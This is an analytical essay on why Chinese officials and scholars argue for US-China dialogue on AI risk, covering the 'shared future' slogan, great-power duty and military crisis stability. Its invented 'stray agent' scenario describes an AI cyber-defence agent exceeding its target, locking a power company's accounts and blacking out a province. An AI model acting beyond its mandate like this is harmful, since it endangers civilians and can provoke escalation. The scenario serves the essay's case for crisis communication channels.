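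In 2015, official translators changed the English wording from "common destiny" to "shared future", though the Chinese phrase stayed the same. *Mingyun* (命运) means destiny or fate. Chen, in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, thinks the translators wanted to avoid a sense of inevitability and an echo of "co-prosperity", Japan's word for its wartime empire in Asia. The change matters for an argument about AI because "future" sounds more hopeful than "fate", which includes the possibility of ruin.

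Officials attach three main commitments to the idea of a shared human future. On sovereignty, Chen finds that the language of common progress rests on older Chinese principles of territorial integrity and non-interference. On development, Hu asked each country in his 2012 report to promote the development of all while pursuing its own. On security, *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, a government document archived by AGORA, compares countries to passengers aboard the same ship, who must work together to be safe. The ship comparison is closest to the scientists' argument, since a leak anywhere can drown everyone.

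### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese diplomats had already applied the phrase to AI in a position paper on AI ethics submitted at the UN in November 2022. On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeats the phrase, at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesperson described the initiative that day as part of China's effort to advance the shared-future vision, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). On 23 October, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General, and the UN published it as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, 2023).

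The opening argues for joint action in two steps. The first is that AI brings risks that are hard to predict, and that governing it is "a common task faced by all countries in the world" that bears on the future of humanity. The second is that countries should therefore build consensus through dialogue and help to build a community with a shared future. The Chinese text on the Shanghai government's website links the two steps more closely by using the word *mingyun* (fate) in both the statement that AI governance bears on the fate of all humankind (攸关全人类命运) and the slogan at the end of the next paragraph.

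The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains eleven proposals. The third is for all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent about military AI, and for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The fifth is for developers to ensure that "AI always remains under human control". A scholar who wants talks with Washington can cite any of these as settled policy.

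Other proposals are less helpful to that scholar. China says all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others' development. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, which is plainly a complaint about American chip controls. The government wants the UN to discuss a new international institution for AI. It mentions neither bilateral talks with the United States nor human extinction.

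Two countries meeting alone might look like an exclusive group. The CISS strategist Sun Chenghao addressed this concern in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He wrote that cooperation between the two is not meant to create a "G2", a pair that runs the world, and reflects only the responsibilities that come with their capabilities. He had to add this disclaimer because the official idea of a shared human future promises every country a say.

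Officials have kept repeating the phrase "shared future". In July 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a meeting in Shanghai that all countries should uphold this vision in governing AI, according to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A year later, also in Shanghai, Xi spoke of a specific danger. MIRI quotes him as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". After that, a Chinese scholar who wanted cover for discussing loss of control could quote Xi directly and no longer needed the general phrase.

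### How proponents use it

*Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu Ying's essay on *The Age of AI* by Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, refers to a shared human future, but its argument does not depend on the idea. Fu argues that China and the United States will shape the technology more than anyone else, that neither can monopolise it, and that both will suffer if they fail to cooperate, as will humanity. She then faults the book for neglecting developing countries and urges China to contribute its own ideas. She mentions the shared future only at the end of this discussion, where she says that such efforts can help to build a community that seeks "a better shared future for humankind".

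Fu Ying had made the main argument years earlier, drawing on the Cold War. In her notes for a 2019 panel with Kissinger, which CISS published in Chinese as 《傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言》 (2020), she asked whether China and the United States would work together so that technology and humanity could coexist, or go separate ways and use technology to harm each other. She recalled that the Americans and the Soviets had agreed on some restraint only after several crises, some of which threatened to destroy humanity, and asked whether it would take a bigger crisis this time. She thought at the time that superintelligence was still far off, so she did not yet base her argument on the risk that a machine might escape.

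At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying argued plainly from the idea of a shared fate. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) reports her saying that AI has the potential to beat humankind if countries confront it on their own, and that only countries working together can rein it in. This is the strongest use of the idea, because her reason for cooperation would disappear if one country could protect itself. CISS used a Chinese summary, 《傅莹:人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰》 (2025), to introduce an article based on her remarks at a side event of the summit. The summary credits China with offering "Chinese wisdom" and lists mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation, but it leaves out the prospect of AI defeating humanity. The editors wrote the summary, so it shows what they thought suitable for Chinese readers, and Fu may have had no part in it.

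The phrase can also make it easier for a speaker to raise an awkward subject. In September 2024 Zeng Yi spoke in Beijing at a seminar on building a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". He said that preventing AI risks was not a contest for international influence and that countries were responding to dangers they could not fully anticipate, according to China Daily's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024). The seminar, with the slogan in its name, gave him an official occasion to say that rivals face the same danger, although this was already acceptable to say a year after the Initiative.

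Asked about political will in a late July 2026 interview with the People's Daily, published in English by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan said that China is "not merely using a slogan" when it speaks of a shared future and is putting the idea into practice. He added that China's duty as a major country is to connect its own development with the world's. Later he said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI, and that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to "hit the pause button". He warned that the stage at which AI improves itself without any human engineers "must be avoided".

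Editors would probably have accepted the frank later passage without the loyal one before it. Beijing rejects calls to slow AI development, and the later passage mentioned a pause in the Party's main newspaper. But Xue only reported the question and did not endorse a pause, and Xi had warned of loss of control earlier the same month.

Xue also saw little reason to expect more from the United States on AI governance for the time being, which he thought made Chinese leadership all the more important. The premise of a shared future, which leads Fu to favor talks with Washington, can therefore also support China working with willing partners while it waits for the Americans. To argue from that premise for talks with the United States in particular, a proponent has to add that the Americans build much of the AI that endangers everyone.

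Several of the most detailed proposals for talks do not use the official phrase. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, starts from the security dilemma, an American political science term for how one state's defences frighten another into arming. She asks the two countries to discuss "existential risks" and human control. Neither she nor Sun uses the phrase in their 2026 essays for the CISS collection, where Sun calls the two countries "co-risk bearers". These essays are in English and written largely for Americans, so the omission could be tact. But Sun and Sun (2024), in *China-US joint efforts can ensure AI helps all*, also left it out of an article for a think-tank platform run by China Daily, a state newspaper. And when CISS published a Chinese translation of Xiao's September 2026 article, the editor called sustained dialogue a strategic necessity in the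 introduction. Chinese scholars can evidently argue for talks in terms of interests, at home as well as abroad.

### Shared future and the survival of the species

Western researchers usually say that AI poses an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell used this idea during the Cold War. In 1955 they appealed to scientists from East and West to warn of nuclear war as "members of the species Man", a phrase Gardels recalls in his account of the Venice meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists. Einstein and Russell asked people to set nationality aside, whereas the official Chinese idea is of a community of sovereign states, each with its own path of development.

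The difference matters when safety and development conflict. Suppose every government agreed to stop training models above a certain size. Someone who cares only about human survival could call the rule fair, since it protects everyone equally. A government that starts from equal rights to develop would object that the rule lets the countries with the largest models keep them and forbids the others to build their own.

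The opposite policy also has a drawback. If ten countries instead of two exercised an equal right to build the most advanced systems, and each ran the same invented 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would rise from 19 to 65 per cent. Xue's interview offers a way round this for now. He thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to work at the frontier, and that other countries can gain a great deal by applying AI in their own industries. The Initiative promises an equal right both to use AI and to build the most powerful systems, but the right to use AI adds far less to the danger of losing control.

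Sun and Sun write that China and the United States should help developing countries enjoy the benefits of AI, "given that" its misuse or loss of control may bring catastrophic risks to all mankind. Those risks are a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't show that the benefits should be shared fairly, which needs a separate argument. The sentence would still look natural to a Chinese official, because security and development belong together in official Chinese thinking.

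The idea of existential risk can be used to argue against cooperation. Someone convinced that AI could end humanity might conclude that the most careful country should race ahead and keep the technology from everyone else. The official idea of a shared human future rules out that conclusion, at least in principle. This strengthens the case for talks between rivals, because it treats other countries as partners with rights of their own.

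### Is it vague, or is it a plan for a Chinese-led order?

Critics often call the phrase vague, and its past uses support them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used it to describe shipments of masks, and in December 2020 the state newswire China News Service condemned the United States by contrasting American conduct with the phrase's cooperative spirit, as Chen recounts. Since China can use the phrase either to invite a country to cooperate or to criticize that country, the phrase cannot settle whether to hold talks. Gao Wen, who puts development first, and Zeng Yi, who wants to slow down, could both endorse it without changing their minds.

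Beijing Review, a state magazine, replies that the term has evolved but its current meaning is "quite clear". Liza Tobin (2018), writing in an American security journal, agreed that outsiders would be wrong to dismiss it as empty propaganda, because she thought it sheds light on Beijing's strategic intentions. Her reason is uncomfortable for the term's defenders, since the more definite the phrase is, the more it looks like a programme for an international order on China's terms.

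In June 2020 India and five Western countries objected to the words "shared vision for a common future" in a draft declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, because they thought the words echoed Chinese political language. Bandurski (2019), in *The Future of Common Destiny*, argues that the Chinese idea of a shared human future puts the rights of nations above the rights of individuals. This could affect AI talks, because the scientists want ways for one country to check another's claims about its models, and a doctrine of non-interference gives a government a reason to refuse inspectors. The Initiative asks for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but it does not specify that foreigners may review them.

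Proponents reply that China does not want to run anything alone. Xue told the People's Daily that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, complements the UN and does not replace it. Sceptics cannot yet test that assurance. A better reply is that the argument for talks does not depend on the phrase "shared future". An American official can think the phrase is a bid for influence, and keep it out of any joint statement, while still accepting Fu's warning in Paris or Sun's point that the two countries bear the same risks. The phrase matters more in Beijing, where proponents can use it to present talks with a rival as something the constitution already favours.

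## Why do they say that great powers have a duty to talk?

If every country would suffer from an AI system that nobody could control, every country has a reason to want such systems governed, and the obvious place to do that is the United Nations. The proponents need a further reason why China and the United States in particular should talk, and they usually find it in the two countries' power. In doing so they often run together three arguments:

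- **Capacity.** Only China and the United States can build the most advanced AI systems, so only they can restrain them.
- **Duty.** Power brings obligations, above all to weaker countries.
- **Standing.** When China settles such questions with the United States, it confirms that the two are equals.

The arguments would justify different kinds of talks. Someone who accepts only the capacity argument would be content with quiet meetings between technicians. A government could meet its duty to weaker countries without the Americans, for example by giving those countries access to AI. Concern for its standing gives Beijing a reason to hold talks even if they achieve nothing, and to walk out if it feels slighted.

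### CICIR's essay of May 2026

CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, published the boldest version of the capacity argument on 13 May 2026, the day Trump landed in Beijing. The essay, by its American studies institute, covers the whole US-China relationship and treats AI as one part of it.

CICIR's *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), translated by the newsletter Sinocism, argues that the old international order is breaking down before a new one exists. It cites the American foreign policy scholar Richard Haass, who blames the United States for turning away from the system it built. The last two changes of order each followed a world war, so whether China and the United States can get along during this one "bears on human peace and the future of the world".

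The researchers call the present relationship a "strategic stalemate" (战略相持). Educated Chinese readers know the term from Mao Zedong, who used it in 1938 for the middle stage of the war against Japan, between China's retreat and its counter-offensive. CICIR may not have intended the whole analogy, but the term suggests that China has stopped losing ground. Shi writes in *How China and the US can coexist peacefully while locked in strategic stalemate* that the researchers believe the stalemate began in a preliminary form during Trump's first term and is now complete, and that conflict is becoming more likely.

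aisafetychina summarises what they wrote about AI. They cited the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, and pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. They warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, information, financial and social crises. Only China and the United States, they argued, have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries to an effective framework.

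The claim about capacity and resources is the easiest to defend, and Xue Lan makes it too. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But governments that don't lead in building AI also have some power over how fast it advances, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

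The claim is weakest on convening power, because Britain brought China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments together at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and they all signed a declaration on AI risk. In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, the CISS strategist Sun Chenghao makes a more modest claim about the great powers, writing that many global initiatives "cannot succeed without their participation". On this view, China and the United States may not be able to deliver a framework, but either could wreck one by staying out. That is enough to justify talks without assuming that the rest of the world is powerless.

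### What "constructive strategic stability" means

CICIR's researchers treat AI as an area where the two countries need "constructive strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定). During the Cold War, "strategic stability" meant roughly that neither nuclear power had a reason to strike first. According to China Policy's *constructive strategic stability explained*, Shen Yi of Fudan University says the new phrase extends the idea to politics, economics, technology and global governance.

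Xi put the phrase to Trump on 14 May, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi then officially defined it. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from Tracking People's Daily, translates his definition, which describes four kinds of stability. In the first, cooperation is the mainstay of the relationship. In the second, competition stays within limits and follows rules. In the third, both governments keep their policies steady so that differences remain manageable. The fourth is a lasting peace. A People's Daily commentary compared acceptable competition to athletics, where rivals spur each other on, and unacceptable competition to boxing.

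Wang said the last kind requires both sides to abide by the three joint communiqués that form the basis of their relations, and to respect each other's social systems, "core interests" and right to development. Taiwan is the most important of China's core interests.

The new formula lets proponents present AI risk talks as part of something both presidents approved, but it also makes the talks vulnerable to every other dispute it covers. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest against American weapons sales to Taiwan. If AI talks are a product of strategic stability in Wang's broad sense, Beijing could justify suspending them in the same way.

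CICIR's essay came out only a day before Xi used the phrase, so it can hardly have given him the idea. The institute probably knew what was coming and wrote to prepare readers for it. Its statement about AI is therefore better evidence of what the leadership was comfortable with than of CICIR's independent judgement.

Some Chinese commentators justify stability without mentioning duty. Wu Xinbo, a specialist on the United States at Fudan, said that it "wins time and space for our development". In these writings, Tracking People's Daily found little interest in managing the world's trouble spots jointly with Washington. If Wu is right about the leadership's motive, Beijing mainly wants to be left in peace, and a shared obligation to govern AI would be an exception to its general approach.

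### Xue Lan on what a leading country owes

Xue Lan makes the duty argument in his People's Daily interview, in Pekingnology's English version. He thinks Europeans and Americans are more anxious about AI because they remember the painful adjustments of the earlier industrial revolutions. China received the technologies of those revolutions when they were already mature, but it is among the leaders in AI. He argues that it therefore has "a responsibility to explore the way forward", as the leading countries did in the first and second industrial revolutions.

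The duty falls on the leading countries because, unlike latecomers, they can't copy rules that others have worked out. Xue adds that societies had decades or even a century to adapt to earlier technologies, whereas a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". He divides the risks into malicious use, loss of control, and wider effects on society. He worries most about loss of control, and says that both it and malicious use have already begun to appear.

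Xue says that China is taking on responsibilities in proportion to its technological development, and he is most specific about what it can provide to other countries. The interviewer, Yang Qiaochu, said that 29 countries, mostly in the developing world, had responded to an initiative China proposed. She also recalled an Ethiopian visitor to Shanghai who valued Chinese AI because it supports Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users. Xue replied that Chinese companies could deploy systems and build infrastructure in such countries on market terms, and that new uses found there would improve AI in China.

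China may sincerely believe in a duty that also opens markets, but meeting it requires little sacrifice, so it does not show how much Beijing would give up for others. Restricting Chinese companies would be a harder test. Xue wants governments to prepare before problems arise, but he does not say which Chinese models the state should hold back.

He does not call for talks with the United States either. Li Yan, who directs the president's office at CICIR, also describes a duty that China could perform without American help. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) worries that power is concentrating in a few technology companies and expects China to play a constructive role "for the well-being of humanity".

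To argue from China's duty to talks with Washington, a proponent also has to appeal to capacity, because China cannot protect weaker countries from American systems without dealing with the Americans. Fu made this connection at the 2019 panel with Kissinger, where she said that the two leading AI nations "bear significant governance responsibilities". Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel now at CISS, made it more simply in September 2026, saying in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* that the two countries have a responsibility to discuss the risks and, if possible, develop common rules.

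The duty is better justified by the principle that whoever creates a danger should contain it, since it is not obvious that being powerful creates a duty. Under this principle, a small country that built an uncontrollable system would owe its neighbours as much care as a great power that did the same, and much more than a great power that built none. The duty would also fall directly on the companies that train the models, as well as on their governments. But this argument has less appeal for an official who wants the world to recognise China as a great power.

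### The doctrine behind the words

The phrase "responsible major country" (负责任大国) entered Chinese diplomacy in the late 1990s. China had won credit abroad for not devaluing its currency during the Asian financial crisis, when a devaluation would have hurt its neighbours' exports. In 2005 Robert Zoellick, deputy secretary of state under George W. Bush, urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder". Zoellick wanted China to help maintain a US-led system, while the Chinese phrase leaves Beijing to decide what its responsibilities are. Fu, for example, offers China's own record as proof of its "sense of responsibility as a major country". She lists the AI principles a government committee issued in 2019, the government's 2021 paper on military AI, and China's signature at Bletchley.

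"Mutual respect" (相互尊重) belongs to the argument about standing. It was one of three elements of the "new type of major-country relations" (新型大国关系) that Xi proposed to Barack Obama in California in June 2013, along with avoiding conflict and win-win cooperation. The next month, Zhang (2013), in *How To Construct A New U.S.-China Great Power Relationship*, began a three-part series on the idea. Fudan set up a research centre for it with CICIR, the army's Academy of Military Science and three other institutions, and a December 2015 report from the centre names the foreign and commerce ministries among its supporters. In 2017 Xia Liping wrote that such a relationship required a new form of strategic stability, so the 2026 formula had circulated among Chinese scholars for years.

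American governments have reacted differently to this language:

- **Obama.** His national security adviser, Susan Rice, said in November 2013 that the United States sought to "operationalize" a new model of major power relations. Officials later dropped the phrase. Critics had warned that it could commit Washington to respecting China's territorial claims.
- **Trump, first term.** Secretary of State Rex Tillerson repeated Xi's list almost word for word in Beijing in March 2017. That December, Trump's National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist" power. By the end of 2018 relations were at a forty-year low, in the judgement of Hu Ran, Zhao Jianwei and Wang Jisi of Peking University, who thought the best available outcome was "struggle without rupture" (斗而不破).
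- **Biden.** His officials avoided the Chinese formulas and spoke of putting guardrails on competition.
- **Trump, second term.** Trump endorsed "constructive strategic stability" and the White House confirmed it, according to CISS's *Da Wei Publishes Article in Contemporary International Relations* (2026). His government's 2026 defense strategy disclaims any wish to "strangle" or "humiliate" China, though it still seeks a favourable balance of power in Asia, as War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* points out.

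The two sides have partly swapped vocabularies. Tracking People's Daily (2026) notes that the Biden administration talked about guardrails in 2022 and 2023, and Chinese writers now talk about managing the boundaries of competition. The newsletter was commenting on an article by Gao Fei of the China Foreign Affairs University, who credits the current dialogue to Chinese strength. He argues that Washington agreed to talk because it learned that "containing and suppressing China does not work".

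Gao's argument can appeal to people whom the scientists cannot persuade. An official who regards loss of control as science fiction may still like the idea of the United States negotiating with China as an equal. But symbolic recognition can be enough for that official. In May, Trump and Xi agreed that their countries had the most important bilateral relationship in the world, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). China gained that recognition without either country accepting any limits on its AI.

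Equality can also have practical implications. An October commentary in Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, argues that Cold War arms control depended on each side recognising the other's legitimate security interests and accepting reciprocal constraints. For AI, this would mean that if American experts examined a Chinese model, Chinese experts could examine an American one. Neither government has offered this, and each can justify refusing the other by insisting on reciprocity.

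### Two powers or 193?

China prefers to discuss world problems at the United Nations and calls itself a developing country. *Plugging the intelligence gap* (Sun and He, 2024) combines the roles of major power and developing country in the phrase "responsible major developing country". The combination is awkward because China speaks for countries without advanced AI while also claiming, through CICIR, that only it and the United States can lead the world to rules for AI.

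Xue and CICIR even differ on who has convening power. Xue says the United Nations has it, and that its 193 members also give it legitimacy, so a country that ignored a UN measure would face moral condemnation. Each is partly right, because the UN can make a rule legitimate but cannot train or test a frontier model, while China and the United States can train and test one but have no authority over other countries.

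The authors mostly reconcile talks between China and the United States with wider rules by putting the talks first. Sun would extend the 2024 understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons to other nuclear states, including Britain, France and Russia, and then take it to the UN. He expects neither government to endorse a formal "G2", but says that in practice they would be "joint agenda-setters". This is a frank admission, because setting the agenda would let them decide a good deal before other countries join.

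Other writers soften the point. CISS director Da Wei and doctoral student Zhou Wuhua call the present era "dual-core, multipolar" (双核多极) in the title of a paper announced in CISS's *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026). The term gives two powers exceptional weight within the multipolar world that Beijing says it favours. Zhou Bo hopes that progress between the two countries would serve as an example for others, and Cai Cuihong insists that the talks stay open to the Global South. Similarly, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone in the same September remarks in which he put the UN at the centre, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

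Joint initiatives by two countries have led to wider agreements before, though not always with the same rules for everyone. Sun cites climate policy. In November 2014 Obama and Xi each announced a target for their own country's emissions, which helped make the Paris Agreement possible a year later. They left other governments to choose their own targets. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way, with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in 1967, but those drafts forbade other countries to acquire the nuclear weapons that the two superpowers already had. China denounced the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

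Whether the two-step argument works for AI depends on which precedent the talks follow. If each government promised to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons, the promise would resemble the climate targets, and few developing countries would object. Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" is closer to the treaty. If the two governments pursued it by restricting models that anyone can download, they would also be deciding what programmers in Ethiopia may use. Neither Sun's essay nor Xue's interview proposes giving those programmers a say before Beijing and Washington reach an agreement.

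## How could talks keep military AI from turning a crisis into a war?

Several Chinese strategists argue for talks because they think military AI could undermine crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a confrontation has reason to strike first or escalate, and neither does so by mistake. Even an official who regards superintelligence as science fiction may worry that a cyber weapon will behave unexpectedly during a confrontation over Taiwan. In the strategists' view, China and the United States need to talk because each might misread the other's forces, and only the country that operates a system can explain what it was doing. This argument does not depend on great powers having special duties.

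### How AI could make a crisis worse

Armed forces buy AI partly for its speed, which is also one of its dangers. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan) finds that Chinese analysts list faster decisions among AI's benefits for their army, but also list shorter decision times among the things that make nuclear war more likely. If one side can find a ship and fire at it within ten minutes, the other has ten minutes to decide whether to move it, defend it or shoot first. Its officers will be tempted to ask software for a recommendation and approve whatever they get. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) warns that a battle at this speed could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them into escalating. *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026) reports that American forces already used a system made by Palantir in the war with Iran to combine data from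 many sources and recommend operations.

Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Chinese and European experts recommending that armed forces deliberately slow AI-assisted decisions at critical stages. A commander who did this alone would give the opponent an advantage, so the advice is much easier to follow if the other side has promised to do the same.

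A quick decision may also rest on a false warning. Military AI can combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages to estimate what an opponent is about to do, and the analysts in Yuan's survey fear that sparse or biased data will make such estimates wrong. Nobody has data from a nuclear war between great powers, so developers must train warning systems largely on exercises and simulations, which may not resemble a real crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more missiles. An officer who cannot see how an AI system reached its conclusion has less information for judging a warning than Petrov had. An enemy could also cause a false alarm on purpose by corrupting the system's data.

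Governments may also mistake a malfunction for an attack, as Xiao Qian fears. In a 2025 paper written with Xiao, Sun Chenghao and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The cause, in the initiation phase, might be a model error that nobody can identify, a signal distorted by natural interference, or a government's decision to attack. The injured country sees only the action and its effects, and a power cut looks much the same whether faulty code or an enemy caused it. Its leaders may have to respond before they know the cause.

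In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao (江天骄), an associate professor at Fudan, describes a case in which neither government intends an attack. One country's defensive AI reacts automatically to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack and retaliates. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that such confusion could last for days.

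Connections between military systems, which strategists call "entanglement", could spread the damage from an attack. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, describes how this could happen through satellites. Nuclear forces rely on satellites for warning and communication, and satellites increasingly carry internet traffic, so a cyberattack on a satellite or its ground station could damage nuclear command even if the attacker had a different target. AI makes this harder to manage because autonomous agents can move between networks quickly, and the AI that helps commanders interpret data becomes a target too.

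Jiang is particularly worried about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, which plans to have about 40,000 satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 in orbit. He fears that the United States could fit such satellites with interceptors or jammers. He also mentions "left of launch", an American strategy of disabling enemy missiles before anyone fires them, partly by hacking. A Chinese officer who knows of that strategy has reason to suspect an American attack when a missile unit's computers fail. Jiang presents the official Chinese view that the problem is the "unilateralism of specific countries", not the technology. His own examples suggest that the technology is also a problem, since a satellite network that carries military and civilian traffic would entangle the two whoever owned it.

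Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖), who now teaches at Tongji University in Shanghai, was working on this problem before AI agents existed. He co-wrote a 2021 report on cyberattacks and nuclear command with Chinese and American colleagues for the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment. Jiang says its warnings did not shape policy in either country. Lu returned to the subject in July 2026 on Tsinghua CISS's podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), hosted by Xiao. The podcast covered new sources of instability from military AI and what the official dialogue should discuss first.

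### The security dilemma

A crisis can also grow out of sensible planning on both sides. In *Escaping the Trap*, Cai and Zhang (2024) argue that AI is changing the traditional arms race because information travels faster and states weigh costs and benefits differently. If China and the United States do not adapt, they could fall into five traps that reinforce one another. Cai and Zhang expect the competition to continue, but want enough cooperation alongside it to restore strategic stability.

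Xiao starts her part of the 2025 paper with the security dilemma, which lies behind the arms race. John Herz, the political scientist who described the dilemma in 1950, argued that states have no higher authority to protect them and cannot be sure of one another's intentions, so the steps each takes to protect itself leave all of them less safe.

According to Yuan, Chinese analysts fear that American AI will find China's nuclear missile launchers on land and at sea, and will improve American defences enough to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. China would then doubt its ability to retaliate, and could build more missiles or keep them ready to fire at short notice. Either step would be prudent for China but would alarm the United States, whose planners would want still better surveillance. In a crisis, Chinese leaders might face what Qi calls a "use it or lose it" dilemma, in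 which they have to fire their missiles early or risk losing them.

Qi thinks the situation is worse than a security dilemma. In Herz's model, states mainly want to protect what they have, whereas China and the United States both hope to use AI to shift the balance in their own favour. They could "win the race but lose security". This is more candid than Xiao's account, which mostly lists American measures such as export controls. Chinese military writers do hope to overtake the United States with AI, and call it "overtaking on the curve" (弯道超车). If Qi is right, talks cannot end the competition by clearing up misunderstandings, because it comes partly from each side's real wish for an advantage, but they could still keep an accident from starting a war.

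### A hypothetical case: the stray agent

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the debate still lacks concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The invented case below borrows Jiang's idea of a dedicated hotline and Qi's short list of facts for the two sides to exchange.

Suppose China is holding large military exercises around Taiwan, and the United States has sent two aircraft carriers toward the area. Hackers have broken into the computers that schedule supplies for American forces in the Pacific. At hour 0, American operators release an AI agent to trace the hackers and lock them out.

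By hour 1 the agent has followed a stolen password to a data centre in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite Taiwan, where the hackers rented a server. The regional electricity company uses the same data centre. The agent mistakes the company's administrators for the hackers and locks their accounts. At hour 2 the engineers lose control of several substations, and part of the province goes dark. One of these substations powers a military station that relays orders to missile units, which the American operators do not know exists. The station switches to its backup line.

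| Hour | Without an agreed channel | With an agreed channel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The operators notice the agent's mistake and stop it. Their commanders tell Beijing nothing, because an admission would reveal how the agent got in. | The operators stop the agent. Within twenty minutes an American duty officer sends Beijing a standard notice. |
| 4 | Chinese analysts see a blackout, a damaged military link and two approaching carriers. They report a probable first step towards an attack. | Chinese technicians compare the notice with their own records. The traffic came from the addresses that the officer listed, and it has stopped. Analysts report a probable accident. |
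| 5 | China disperses its mobile missile launchers so that a strike cannot destroy them. Its hackers shut down a port in Guam. | China restores power and strengthens its cyber defences, but leaves its launchers where they are. |
| 6 | An American AI system classifies the dispersal as possible preparation for a launch. American bombers go on alert. | The Americans send a second notice that lists every account the agent locked. |
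| 7 | Each government has good evidence that the other is preparing for war, and neither has planned one. | Beijing protests publicly. The exercises and the dispute over Taiwan continue. |

The notice contains the items on Qi's list: the time window, the sector affected, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs that someone is faking the incident, and the steps taken to contain it. Qi would use the channel only to find out whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", and leave blame for later. The Chinese technicians can check several of these items. For example, they can test a claim that the traffic came from certain addresses and has stopped, while a false claim that the attack was an accident would be harder to test.

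The channel would not always help. A government planning a real attack could send the same notice to make its opponent hesitate. The Americans in this example also recognise their mistake quickly. If the agent had failed in a way that nobody could identify, they might have spent hours wondering whether it was theirs. Jiang would let a government use the hotline to say that it was still investigating. This would reassure Chinese leaders less, but they would at least know that someone in Washington was surprised too.

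### What the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue has produced

Chinese and American experts have discussed such cases since October 2019, when CISS and Brookings began their Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying started it with John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, admit that progress was halting as relations worsened, but say the two teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their lowest. The teams met in third countries, invited officials to observe, and sent summaries to their governments. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds.

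The early rounds covered how AI-enabled weapons identify targets, what data they learn from, and whether they can comply with international law. Few real cases of military AI were available, so the teams invented scenarios, including ones with autonomous weapons, systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle.

By April 2024 the teams had agreed on several principles, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. AI-enabled weapons should have appropriate human oversight and comply with the laws that require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Biden endorsed something close to the last principle seven months later. The timing suggests the dialogue may have helped, though the idea was not unique to it.

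The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary. Xiao and Zhu write of "consensus on 25 terms", but the consensus was on which terms the two teams needed to explain to each other, and each side wrote its own definitions. Brookings explains that the teams compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published instead of looking for a shared one. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 25 numbered entries, and the American experts published a parallel list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

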